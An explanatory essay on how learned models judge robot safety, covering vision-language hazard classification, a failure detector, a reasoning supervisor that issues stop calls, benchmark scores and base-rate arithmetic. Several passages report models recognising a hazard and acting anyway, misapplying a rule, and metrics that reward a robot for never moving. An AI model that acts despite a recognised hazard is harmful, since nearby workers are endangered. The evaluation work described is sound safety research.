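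The effect of a prompt's wording is harder to establish. Farooq and colleagues tried prompts that differed in how they described the image order, the current frame, the labels and the motion data, then chose one for all three models. They warn that other wordings could produce different predictions. Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) compared three prompting strategies in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, asking models to sort pictures from a robot's viewpoint into four levels of danger. Qwen-VL with an advanced prompt recognised far more of the high-danger cases than the other models.

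Rudas and Kuzmenko also examined whether the models could locate the person in the picture. Models that classified the danger correctly were no better at locating the person, so a correct label may rest on something else in the scene, such as clutter or a narrow corridor. This weakness is typical of the design. A model that has learned to associate crowded aisles with danger will score well in tests where the two occur together, but will return "safe" when a worker stands close to the robot in an open, tidy hall.

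### A failure detector inside the control model

A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction directly into movements. As it does so, it calculates long lists of numbers, called internal features, which give engineers another source of evidence. *SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that uses these features to estimate whether the robot is about to fail at its task. Such detectors are useful because, according to the paper, these models succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% at new ones.

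The method builds on a pattern the researchers found when they plotted the features of one control model, π0-FAST, in simulated household tasks. When the robot was failing, the features fell in the same region of the plot, whatever the task. In one attempt, the features moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

At each time step t, a small neural network g converts the features e_t into a single number, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The failure score is the running sum:

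s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

The detector raises an alarm when the score s_t exceeds a limit δ_t, which changes during the attempt. The researchers set the limit for each moment to the average score of successful attempts at that moment, plus a margin. After an alarm, either the software aborts the task or a person takes over.

Suppose the network outputs 0.1 per step while all goes well. After 100 steps the score is 10. Suppose the limit at that point is 15 and rises by 0.1 per step. If the robot then drops the object and the output jumps to 0.8, the score gains 0.7 per step on the limit and crosses it at the eighth step. Because the score is a running sum, a single odd reading does not push it over the limit, but a real failure is detected after a short delay. The score also cannot fall, so if the robot picks the object up again, the score still climbs, but more slowly.

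To train the network, the researchers need only recorded attempts and a label y for each, 1 for failure and 0 for success. Training minimises this sum over all attempts:

L = Σ [ y · Σ_t (t − s_t) + (1 − y) · Σ_t s_t ]

The first part applies only to failed attempts and shrinks as s_t approaches its maximum, t. The second applies only to successful attempts and shrinks as s_t approaches zero. Nobody has to mark the moment at which an attempt went wrong, which saves a lot of labour. The network has only two layers, and training usually takes less than a minute.

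Because this shortcut labels every step of a failed attempt as failing, including the good ones before the mistake, the network also learns to recognise attempts that look unpromising from the start. For π0-FAST in simulation, the detector predicted 40% of the failures after just the first time step. An alarm that early probably reflects the difficulty of the situation more than anything the robot has done.

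A second version replaces the sum with an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step. Its score stays between 0 and 1 and can fall after rising. The researchers train it with binary cross-entropy, −Σ_t [ y log s_t + (1 − y) log(1 − s_t) ], which penalises confident errors most heavily.

The researchers measured both versions by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. One of the simulators stops an attempt as soon as it succeeds but lets failures run to the end, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would have looked perfect. To prevent this, the researchers compared scores at the same time step for all attempts at a task.

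| ROC-AUC | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, running sum | 81% | 78% |
| Simulation, LSTM | 82% | 77% |
| Real robot arm, running sum | 87% | 64% |
| Real robot arm, LSTM | 77% | 59% |

The best alternative method had a ROC-AUC of 74% on new tasks in simulation and 60% on new tasks with the real arm. The real-arm tests, which covered 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each, are the better guide to practice, and they show that most of the skill disappears when the task is new. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. The control model's own confidence in its movements was even less useful, scoring between 46% and 54% on new tasks with the real arm.

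The larger problem for a worker nearby is that the score estimates whether the robot will complete its task, which differs from all four meanings of "safe" in the warehouse example. One of the 13 tasks was to pick up a knife and put it on a plate. If the arm swept the knife past someone's wrist and then put it on the plate, the attempt would count as a success, and training on it would push the detector towards a low score. Another task was to unfold a cloth. If the arm failed to do so, the detector should raise an alarm even though nobody was at risk. A panel that displayed "no alarm" as a green "safe" would therefore be misleading even if the detector never made a mistake.

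### A reasoning model that supervises the robot

A second model can supervise the control model and monitor both the robot and its surroundings. Google DeepMind released one such supervisor, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning"), on 30 July 2026. According to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), it builds on the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash, accepts text, images, video and audio, and produces only text.

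A model's text output can control a robot through tool calls. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers declare the robot's controls as tools, then stream video to the model. A tool may be a vision-language-action model, a navigation command or any function the developers write, such as one that stops the motors. When the model outputs a tool's name, software runs that tool, and a lower-level model or program moves the robot.

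The verdict here is an action. It is "unsafe" if the model calls the stop function or refuses to pass on a command, and "safe" otherwise. The operator sees no score, and no written threshold separates the two verdicts unless the developers put one in their instructions.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work automatically once the area is clear. Google DeepMind (2026) says the model can trigger safety tool calls and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, which it calls a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. These are the developer's own findings, and Hansen and Xu do not define "nearby" or give the number of trials. A new benchmark from the company tests whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is a form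 of abstention, which the other three designs lack.

Developers can make the rules more exact by putting numbers in them. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a language model that supervises a humanoid under written rules of this kind, one of which limits the robot to 30% of its maximum speed when a person is less than 1.0 m away. A depth camera sends the distance to both the language model and a separate monitor that checks compliance, so an engineer can compare what the model did with what the rule required. The model receives the rules only once, in its opening instructions, and has to apply them however much conversation and video follow.

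The model typically fails by not making the call, and this can happen even when it recognises the hazard. The models in *SayDo*, for example, flagged a hazard and then acted anyway. Automatic resumption adds a second way to fail. If the worker crouches behind a crate and the model no longer detects her, the area appears clear and the robot starts moving again. Pereira and colleagues' controller also restarted automatically, but it kept the robot still whenever it could not confirm that it had detected everyone.

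*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which an interrupted light curtain or a pressed emergency button brings the robot to a balanced standstill. The robot stays there until someone clears the area and acknowledges the stop on a control panel. A lidar also stops the robot for obstacles, but the paper leaves this function out of its safety case because nobody has established how reliable it is.

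ER 2 is in the same position as that lidar, because Google DeepMind's model card forbids safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, says a similar stopping feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". For another of its robot models, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends layers of protection in which reasoning models handle high-level, semantic safety, meaning hazards that depend on what things are and how people use them. ER 2 may therefore stop a robot from handing someone a hot pan, a hazard that a laser scanner would not recognize, but it cannot replace the scanner.

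### Delayed, missing and frozen input

In all four designs, the verdict applies to an earlier moment, because the scene changes while the software computes. If a model needs 0.8 seconds per verdict and takes each new image only after finishing with the previous one, the image behind each verdict is 0.8 seconds old when the verdict appears and 1.6 seconds old just before the next verdict replaces it.

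The designs differ greatly in how much delay they add. *SAFE* reports that its detector adds less than a millisecond, under 1% of the time the control model takes. However, the control model plans several movements at a time and carries out some of them before it takes a new observation, and the score cannot change until then. Vision-language models slow down as they receive more images. Farooq and colleagues stopped at 32 frames because longer histories ran their computers out of memory. Hansen and Xu advertise a latency of less than a second for ER 2. In a test of locating exact moments in video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was off by 0.96 seconds on average.

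Old information can also enter through the labels. For one of their three sets of recordings, Farooq and colleagues labelled each two-second window by the shortest distance within it. A frame could therefore be labelled "unsafe" because of an obstacle the robot had already passed. At the start of a recording, by contrast, the model had only one frame, which could not show whether anyone was approaching.

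The table shows what each design would output when it has no new information about the worker, assuming the engineers have added no further checks.

| Design | She is in view, but the model misses her | The camera keeps sending the same image | The camera or connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with distance rule | "Safe", because there is no overlap | The same verdict again | The last verdict stays on the panel |
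| Vision-language model | The label that the rest of the scene suggests | The same label again | The last label stays on the panel |
| Failure detector | No alarm, unless the task is also failing | Probably no alarm, as the score grows at its usual rate | The score stays where it was |
| Reasoning supervisor | No stop call, and a halted robot may resume | No new reason for a stop call | No stop call arrives |

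Most of these outputs amount to "safe", because each design has to detect something before it warns. A certified scanner instead has to keep confirming that the zone is clear, and the robot stops when that confirmation ends. Engineers can give a learned model some of the same behaviour. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, the robot makes a protective stop whenever its camera disconnects, because the camera is not a safety-rated sensor.

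That rule does not cover a camera that stays connected but repeats an old image, or one with a carton in front of its lens. To catch a repeated image, the camera itself can stamp each picture with its capture time, and the panel can switch from "safe" to "cannot tell" once the newest picture is more than, say, half a second old. A camera with a blocked lens still produces new pictures with correct times, so the software has to test separately whether the camera can see the aisle, for instance by checking for a marker on the far wall.

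## How accurate learned verdicts have proved

A model can misjudge a scene even when its picture is clear and current. Researchers measure how often this happens by running models on recordings, written scenarios and generated videos, then comparing the answers with labels they assume are correct. Scores range from about 1% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the models and questions, but some comes from the labels.

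### Three small models and a sticker

Farooq and colleagues tested three publicly downloadable models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They ran each model with and without lidar and motion data, and with 16 lengths of image history, which makes 96 configurations. Every configuration labelled the same 34,912 frames from 25 recordings.

The most accurate configuration was Qwen2.5-VL with 28 frames and no other data, which labelled 73.37% of the frames correctly. Always answering "safe" would have been right 71.6% of the time, since 24,996 of the frames were safe, so the best configuration labelled only about 620 more frames correctly than that baseline. Only 19 of the 96 configurations beat the baseline, and all 19 used Qwen2.5-VL. InternVL reached at most 66.2% and LLaVA-OneVision at most 66.9%.

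On Macro-F1, which gives the three classes equal weight, labelling every frame with the most common class would score only 27.8%. All 96 configurations scored higher, and the best, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 frames plus lidar and motion data, reached 44.9%. The models therefore had some ability to recognise danger, mostly in the middle class, "potentially unsafe". With the lidar and motion data, Qwen2.5-VL recognised 50% of the potentially unsafe frames, compared with 31% from images alone. About half of the frames it called "potentially unsafe" belonged to that class.

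No configuration exceeded 1.06% recall for the unsafe class (15 of 1,419 frames). The models may have labelled some of the other 1,404 frames "potentially unsafe" rather than "safe", since both labels count as misses.

The models' failures with lidar data are harder to excuse. For the recordings from PAL Robotics, a robot maker, the researchers derived each label from the robot's front laser scan. In half of the configurations, the prompt also gave the model an obstacle distance from lidar. Comparing this distance with 0.35 m would reproduce most of PAL's "unsafe" labels, because the researchers used nearly the same rule to make them. The models received the distance but not the cut-off, and they still almost never answered "unsafe". An engineer has little reason to ask one of these models about a hazard that a sensor can measure as a distance.

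Giving models more input did not reliably improve their verdicts. In 96 comparisons of images alone against images with sensor data, Farooq and colleagues found 15 statistically significant differences. In 8 of those, the model did better without the sensor data. Longer histories did not reliably help either. InternVL's accuracy on images alone fell from 66% with 2 frames to 49% with 18, despite a brief recovery to 64% at 14. An engineer who adds a sensor or lengthens the history has to retest the whole configuration.

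### What the distance labels count as danger

All these figures measure agreement with a distance rule, and the researchers used a different rule for each set of recordings. The sets also differ in how much danger they contain.

| Recordings | Frames | Safe | Potentially unsafe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRoN: indoors, among people | 16,862 | 15,273 | 1,378 | 211 |
| PAL Robotics: indoors, around obstacles | 9,249 | 5,518 | 2,769 | 962 |
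| CrowdBot: outdoors, in crowds | 8,801 | 4,205 | 4,350 | 246 |

A verdict that was the same for every frame would be correct for 91% of the HuRoN frames and 48% of the CrowdBot frames. Any accuracy figure for the combined set therefore depends partly on how many frames came from each source.

More than two thirds of the unsafe frames come from PAL's three recordings, where "unsafe" meant that anything, whether a person or a cupboard, was less than 0.35 m in front of the robot. The recall of 1% therefore mostly reflects performance when robots were close to obstacles, and only partly when they were close to people. A robot that drives up to a table to fetch something comes within 0.35 m of it on purpose. A camera mounted high on the robot may not show an object that close to the robot's base.

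The cut-offs also don't depend on speed. A robot standing still half a metre from a seated person is "unsafe" under the HuRoN rule. A robot moving at 1 metre per second towards a worker 1.3 m away is "safe", although the warehouse robot with the slow sensor needed 1.97 m at that speed. A model that sensibly followed the prompt, which gave no distances, could be marked wrong in both situations.

It is unclear how many of the errors arise this way. The researchers used video to check the HuRoN labels by hand, which guards against faulty sensor readings, but the labels still follow the same rule. Labels based only on human judgement would also contain errors; Wang and Xu's expert reached only 74% on collisions. For a warehouse, a better reference would combine measured distance and speed with a reviewer's judgement and record how often the two disagree.

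### Warnings that come too early

A model that fails to label the moment of contact may still be useful if it reacts to the approach. Farooq and colleagues tested this on 86 unsafe events, counting "potentially unsafe" as a warning. They chose 24 configurations of InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL by their classification results before looking at the warnings, so they could not select the ones that gave the best warnings.

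The table shows five of the 24. It uses the most generous time window, which accepts a warning up to five seconds earlier than the robot needs.

| Configuration | Timely | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| InternVL, 30 frames and sensor data | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 6 frames and sensor data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
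| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 frames and sensor data | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

Two configurations gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, a coverage of 98%. This is far better than one would expect from the recall of 1%, and the paper reasonably concludes that signs of danger are visible in the frames before an event. But no configuration gave timely warnings for more than 19 events (22%). With the narrowest window, one second, the best result was 9.

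Most of the remaining warnings came too early, before the generous window opened. For a robot that needs two seconds to react and stop, that window opens seven seconds before the event. A worker who looks up at an earlier warning may see nothing wrong and carry on.

However, the definition of "too early" may unfairly penalize some configurations. The analysis uses one warning time per event and does not specify which warning counts if the model gives several. If the first one counts, a warning that comes on ten seconds before contact and stays on until then is classed as too early, even though the worker could still see it at the right moment. Such a warning would be more useful than one that flashes and goes out.

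Coverage has the opposite weakness. The analysis starts from the unsafe events and works backwards, so it leaves out warnings that no event followed. A panel that always returned "potentially unsafe" would therefore achieve almost complete coverage.

InternVL's accuracy suggests that it called many safe frames "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe". With 6 frames, one of the two settings with the highest coverage, it labelled 54.29% of all frames correctly and about 15,960 incorrectly. Only 9,916 frames in the set were not safe. Even if it mislabelled all of those, the other 6,040 or so errors must have been on safe frames, which means it mislabelled at least 24% of all safe frames. If it labelled half of the potentially unsafe frames correctly, that share rises to about 41%.

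A worker in the aisle would see such a panel display a warning for at least a quarter of the time when nothing happened. Coverage is informative only alongside the number of warnings per uneventful hour, which Farooq and colleagues do not report in their timing analysis.

The differences between configurations also rest on few cases. Each of the 86 events accounts for 1.2 percentage points, so 18 and 19 timely warnings are practically the same result. If the events were independent, 19 in 86 would be compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 32%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many events come from the same recordings.

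### More confident when wrong

An operator could tolerate frequent errors if the model's confidence were low whenever it was wrong. Farooq and colleagues tested this by calculating the correlation between a model's confidence (the probability it assigned to the label it chose) and whether that label was right. A correlation of +1 would mean that confidence separates right labels from wrong ones perfectly, 0 that it is uninformative, and a negative value that the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

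With images alone, Qwen2.5-VL's correlation was between 0.29 and 0.35 at every history length, so its confidence was of some use. LLaVA-OneVision's ranged from 0.06 to 0.29. InternVL's was negative in every case for which the paper gives a value, and fell to around −0.5 with 26 to 32 frames. Adding lidar and motion data raised it to about +0.1 at those lengths, but it remained negative at most of the shorter ones.

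Engineers might decide to show only confident verdicts and pass the doubtful ones to a person. With InternVL and 32 frames of video, confidence and correctness had a correlation of −0.5, so this safeguard would tend to put the wrong verdicts on the panel and send the right ones for checking. InternVL gave the best warnings, but its confidence was the least reliable of the models tested. Because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, these correlations describe the 25 recordings rather than thousands of independent tests. The negative correlation still matters, because engineers who assume that confidence is at least roughly informative could make a system worse by using it.

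### Larger models on injuries and video

Results from three small models untrained for the task are weak evidence of what the largest models can do. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the main OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models of September 2025 on the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* Almost all of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which developed one of the model families tested.

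A language model wrote the benchmark's scenarios and possible actions from short descriptions of real injuries, which about 100 hospitals in the United States report to a national surveillance system. In one version of the process, a second model criticised the drafts. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The tested model has to choose the most likely injury from four options, judge its severity and say how a proposed action would change the risk.

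On these written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the injury in 92.3% of cases on average and correctly judged whether it would be highly severe in 88.7%. Smaller models were worse at identifying the type of injury, with GPT-5 mini 20% below GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano 5% below. This is a problem for robots that monitor their surroundings continuously, because they need a fast model, often one that runs on the robot itself.

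The 92.3% mostly measures how well a model identifies the kind of danger, not whether it can tell safe from unsafe, because human raters found a possible injury in all but 6 of the 319 scenarios. A model that labelled every scenario dangerous would lose almost nothing on this part of the benchmark. Scores were lower on the questions about actions, which are closer to a "go" or "no-go" decision. The top models reached 74% on the effect of a proposed action and 66% on how severe the most likely injury would be after it.

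Scores fell further when the models watched the accident on video instead of reading about it. Accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, while the drop was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The written scenario mentions the pill and the child explicitly, but a model watching the video has to pick them out from everything else in the room, as a robot would.

Gemini's smaller drop needs some caution because Google's own video generator made the clips and the pipeline that wrote the scenarios used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both may have suited Gemini better than its competitors. Of the 287 clips, 94 show a realistic injury and 193 show none but could confuse a model. Including these harmless cases makes the video part a fairer test of a safety verdict than the text part.

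### The last moment to intervene

For clips where someone is hurt, Jindal and colleagues also asked models for the last moment when intervening could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average, and within half a second in 56% of the videos. The other models varied widely.

At walking pace, 0.75 seconds is 1.2 m of travel, about the whole separation distance for the warehouse robot with the fast sensor. The direction of the error matters most, because a robot that stops half a second after the last possible moment does not prevent the injury, whereas stopping half a second before it only wastes a little time. The headline measure counts both as successes because it accepts any answer within half a second of the human one. Jindal and colleagues also reported early and late answers separately, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered early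 more often than GPT-5.

The task is also easier than live monitoring. The clips run from a safe state to an unsafe one, and the question concerns an injury already shown in the video, so a model can work backwards from the injury to the last chance to prevent it. A robot in an aisle has to decide while several outcomes are still possible, most of them harmless.

The human answers are also inexact. Five people judged each clip, and the researchers kept only clips for which the standard deviation of the raters' times was below one second. The model's average error of 0.75 seconds is within the disagreement they accepted among raters, so some of it may come from the raters' inexact answers.

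Jindal and colleagues likewise removed written scenarios on which the raters had low consensus. They required 60% agreement for the videos and 80% for the images in another part of the benchmark. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes borderline scenes, such as a worker who might or might not step into the robot's path. The scores therefore cover only cases on which people largely agree. A verdict system in daily use also has to handle borderline cases, and it would probably do worse on them.

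### Pointing, refusing and asking for help

In the image part of ASIMOV-2.0, the verdict is an action, as it was for the reasoning supervisor. The researchers give the model a rule about the robot's body, such as a 10 kg limit for each arm, and ask it to point to the items in a picture that the robot may handle. They count a violation if any point lands on a forbidden item.

The violation rate ranged from 38.6% for the best model to 75% for the worst. Many of the strongest models' errors involved the shape and type of the gripper, such as misjudging where a simple clamp could hold an object without it swinging. Such facts about machines rarely appear in everyday text and photographs.

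Some violations had little to do with failing to recognise the hazard. In one picture, part of a climbing rope was smoking and glowing, and the robot's rule was to touch nothing hot from friction. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 correctly identified the hot part but then pointed to it, because it had misread the request as one for items that broke the rule. Many of the *SayDo* episodes also combined a correct description of the danger with a wrong verdict.

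More reasoning before the answer reduced violations, especially for small models, although the GPT models did not improve steadily at the highest reasoning settings. Jindal and colleagues then trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on 200 further examples in which the reasoning listed every object, marked each as allowed or forbidden, and then gave the answer. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all, and its reasoning was half as long. The training pictures came from the same generator as the test pictures, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

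The measure has the same flaw as coverage, because a model that points to nothing never commits a violation. Every picture also contains at least one forbidden item, so there is no picture in which caution is unnecessary. The researchers partly checked for this by testing the trained model on a separate pointing benchmark, where its accuracy did not fall significantly. The model therefore probably had not just stopped pointing, but the result does not show how often it refuses an object it could safely lift.

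Under a strict criterion for tests of whole robots, an episode is safe only if the robot does not move. An arm that starts towards a knife, stops after 5 cm and returns counts as unsafe, just like one that completes the dangerous task. A robot whose motors have failed gets a perfect score. The criterion is easy to apply and avoids disputes about how much movement is too much, but it measures inaction. To measure judgement, researchers need to pair each dangerous task with a similar harmless one and report both how often the robot refuses the dangerous task and how often it carries out the harmless one.

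Refusal is also not always the safest response. If a robot already has someone's sleeve in its gripper, standing still keeps the person trapped. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how models understand and respond to risk, therefore includes the choice between letting the robot recover on its own and handing control to a person. Both a model and human reviewers checked the benchmark's safety decisions. The human check matters because a reviewing model may have the same blind spots as the models being tested.

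The numerical limits in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, such as halting when a person is within half a metre, are a narrower test. The paper concedes that a simple monitor can easily enforce such limits, but argues that a model that can't follow a numerical limit can't be trusted with vaguer safety goals.

That is a reasonable warning about consistency, but how well a model applies a distance limit does not necessarily predict how well it recognises hazards. A model may apply the limit poorly and still know that a pill is dangerous to a toddler, and a perfect record on the half-metre rule would not show that it recognises a pan as hot. Engineers can leave the distance limit to the monitor and should test the model on the judgements that only the model can make.

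### Google's figures for the models of 2026

The models in ASIMOV-2.0 now have successors. When Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026, it published safety scores for that model, its predecessor and two competitors. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), an article from a company that sells customer-support software, reproduces the scores as follows.

| Model | Human proximity (1 m) | Safety instruction following |
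|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 93.0% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 95.9% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 51.1% | 47.2% |

The developer produced all of these results, including those for its competitors. Hansen and Xu say the first test measures spatial awareness in detecting people, and the second measures whether a model keeps to physical constraints while it reasons. ER 1.6 came out in April 2026, and four months later its successor scored 42 percentage points higher on human proximity, so any statement about what current models can do in this area goes out of date within months.

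ER 2's 93.0% and the small open models' 1.06% come from different tests, so the gap between them does not show that the problem has been solved. The small models had to sort frames into three classes by unstated distances, with no training for the task. ER 2 was built for robots, and its developer designed its test. The low recall in the study by Farooq and colleagues is good evidence against using those three models, with that prompt, to recognise a dangerous moment, but weak evidence about ER 2 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which the study did not test. ER 2's score is equally weak evidence about a small model that runs on the robot itself.

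The 93.0% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many test cases had a person within a metre. If one case in ten did, a model that missed half of those people and made no other mistake would score 95%. If the figure is instead the share of nearby people that ER 2 detected, the model would miss a worker who approaches the robot ten times an hour about once every 86 minutes. The predecessor's 51.1% would be about as accurate as tossing a coin if half of the cases had someone nearby.

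*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for refusing commands and asking for help, but the launch material includes no scores. Utomo notes that Google's post gives no figures for it, and Google DeepMind's model card refers readers to a separate safety technical report. These abilities matter more for a supervising model than detecting a person, which a laser scanner already does well. The scores to look for are how often ER 2 refuses harmless commands and asks for help unnecessarily, as well as how often it refuses correctly.

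Even perfect verdicts on single images would not guarantee that the robot stops in time. According to Utomo, Google's documentation limits the streaming version of ER 2 to one camera image per second. A worker at walking pace covers 1.6 m in that time. She can be 2.5 m from the robot in one image, correctly labelled as clear, and 0.9 m away in the next, so she may cross the one-metre limit before the model receives an image that shows it.

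## What a verdict means when danger is rare

A score such as ER 2's 93% measures a model's performance on a set of test cases, but the worker in the aisle has to rely on a single verdict. The probability that this verdict is right is called its predictive value, and it depends on both how good the model is and how common danger is.

### From test scores to predictive values

Suppose the panel has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity and gives 10,000 verdicts. Suppose also that 4% of the situations are dangerous, which is about the share of unsafe frames in the recordings that Farooq and colleagues used.

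| | Dangerous in truth | Harmless in truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "unsafe" | 380 | 480 | 860 |
| Verdict "safe" | 20 | 9,120 | 9,140 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Of the 860 warnings, 380 (44%) are right. Of the 9,140 "safe" verdicts, 20 (0.22%) are wrong. Most warnings are false because there are 24 harmless situations for every dangerous one, so 5% of the harmless situations (480) outnumber 95% of the dangerous ones (380).

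Bayes' rule gives the same results without a table. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the base rate, then

P(dangerous, given "unsafe") = s·b / [s·b + (1 − c)(1 − b)]

P(dangerous, given "safe") = (1 − s)·b / [(1 − s)·b + c(1 − b)]

The first line divides the correct warnings by all warnings, and the second divides the false "safe" verdicts by all "safe" verdicts. The next table repeats both calculations for the same panel at other base rates. Three of these rates are the shares of unsafe frames in the separate sets of recordings from Farooq and colleagues.

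| Share of situations that are dangerous | A warning is right | A "safe" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4% (PAL Robotics) | 69% | 0.61% |
| 4% | 44% | 0.22% |
| 2.8% (CrowdBot) | 35% | 0.15% |
| 1.25% (HuRoN) | 19% | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.005% |

If one situation in a thousand is dangerous, more than 98% of the panel's warnings are false, and people tend to ignore an alarm that is wrong so often. At 95% sensitivity, the panel would need a specificity of about 99.9% for half of its warnings to be correct.

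Real tests behave this way too. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test* compares blood tests for glanders, an infectious disease of horses. A positive result from the complement fixation test is right 45.4% of the time if 3% of the animals are infected, but only 2.6% of the time if 0.1% are infected. A negative result is right at least 99.9% of the time in both cases. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem in cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate gives mostly false warnings.

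### How much a "safe" verdict adds

When 0.1% of situations are dangerous, the panel's "safe" verdicts are right 99.995% of the time. That figure is high mainly because danger is rare. Calling every situation "safe" would be right 99.9% of the time. If a panel had the same specificity but missed half of all dangerous situations, its "safe" verdicts would still be right 99.95% of the time.

An engineer can see the difference by comparing the probability of danger before and after the verdict. Before the verdict, it is 1 in 1,000. The sticker doesn't change that. A "safe" verdict lowers it to about 1 in 1,900 if it comes from the panel that misses half of all dangers, and to about 1 in 19,000 if it comes from the panel with 95% sensitivity.

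Odds make this comparison easier. A 4% chance of danger is odds of 1 to 24, and a verdict multiplies the odds by a fixed number, its likelihood ratio:

- for "unsafe", s / (1 − c), which is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19
- for "safe", (1 − s) / c, which is 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19

A warning has a likelihood ratio of 19, so it raises the odds of danger from 1 to 24 to 19 to 24. That is 19 chances in 43, or the 44% in the table. The likelihood ratio does not depend on the base rate, so a supplier cannot improve it by testing in a quiet aisle. The sticker's ratio is 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

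The 99.995% is also an average over all situations, including the many in which nobody would think to consult the panel. Suppose the worker sees the arm begin to swing and puts the chance of danger at 50%. A "safe" verdict then lowers that chance to 5%, if the panel's errors are unrelated to what she saw. This is a thousand times the 0.005% that the supplier could quote for the same verdict.

### Errors per hour and per dangerous event

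The engineer has to convert percentage error rates into errors per shift, because that is how a worker experiences them. Suppose the panel updates once a second and a four-second dangerous event occurs once an hour. The panel then gives 3,600 verdicts an hour, of which 4, or about 0.1%, come during the dangerous event.

With 95% specificity, the panel shows "unsafe" for about 180 harmless seconds every hour. These could be 180 separate one-second flashes or six half-minute alarms. The specificity per verdict is the same either way, but the two panels would be very different to work beside.

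Misses are harder to convert into a rate of missed events, because that rate depends on whether errors occur independently or together. With 95% sensitivity, the panel wrongly shows "safe" for an average of 0.2 seconds an hour, or one such verdict every five hours. If errors are independent from one verdict to the next, the panel misses all four seconds of an event with a probability of 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. At one event an hour, that is one wholly missed event in 18 years of continuous operation. If the panel instead either recognises a person throughout an event or not at all, the same sensitivity means it misses one event in 20, or one every 20 hours.

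If only the first two verdicts come early enough for the worker to react, the independent panel's failure rate rises to 1 in 400 events, while the all-or-nothing panel's stays at 1 in 20.

A missed event does not always injure someone. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, set out how to get from a detector's errors to crashes in self-driving cars. They separate how often a hazardous scenario arises, how often the detector produces the particular run of errors that is dangerous in it, and how often a crash follows. For the aisle, the equivalent would be:

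injuries per hour = dangerous events per hour × share missed × share of missed events that injure someone

If dangerous events occur once an hour, the panel misses 5% of them and, say, 1% of the missed events end in injury, there is one injury every 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. This assumes that the worker relies entirely on the panel. If she also watches the arm, a smaller share of the missed events will end in injury.

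### Why repeated verdicts share their errors

The result of that calculation depends on whether misses occur singly or in runs. Learned models' misses mostly occur in runs, because each camera image closely resembles the next and the model reacts to both in the same way.

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives a worked example from a recorded drive. A tracker, software that links detections over time, has been following a car and puts the probability that it exists at 99.9%. The detector then misses the car three times in a row, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs the laser light. If the tracker assumes that misses are independent, with a 5% chance each, three in a row have a probability of 1 in 8,000. That is much less likely than the 1 in 1,000 chance that the car was never there, so the tracker lowers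 the probability that the car exists to 11%. If the tracker allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%. The detector finds the car again at the next step.

Assuming that errors are independent can make a system look far safer than it is. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. If the detector misses 5% of the time and its errors are independent, 14 misses in a row would occur less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts. But a detector that does not recognise the back of an unusual trailer could miss 14 times in a row the first time it encounters one.

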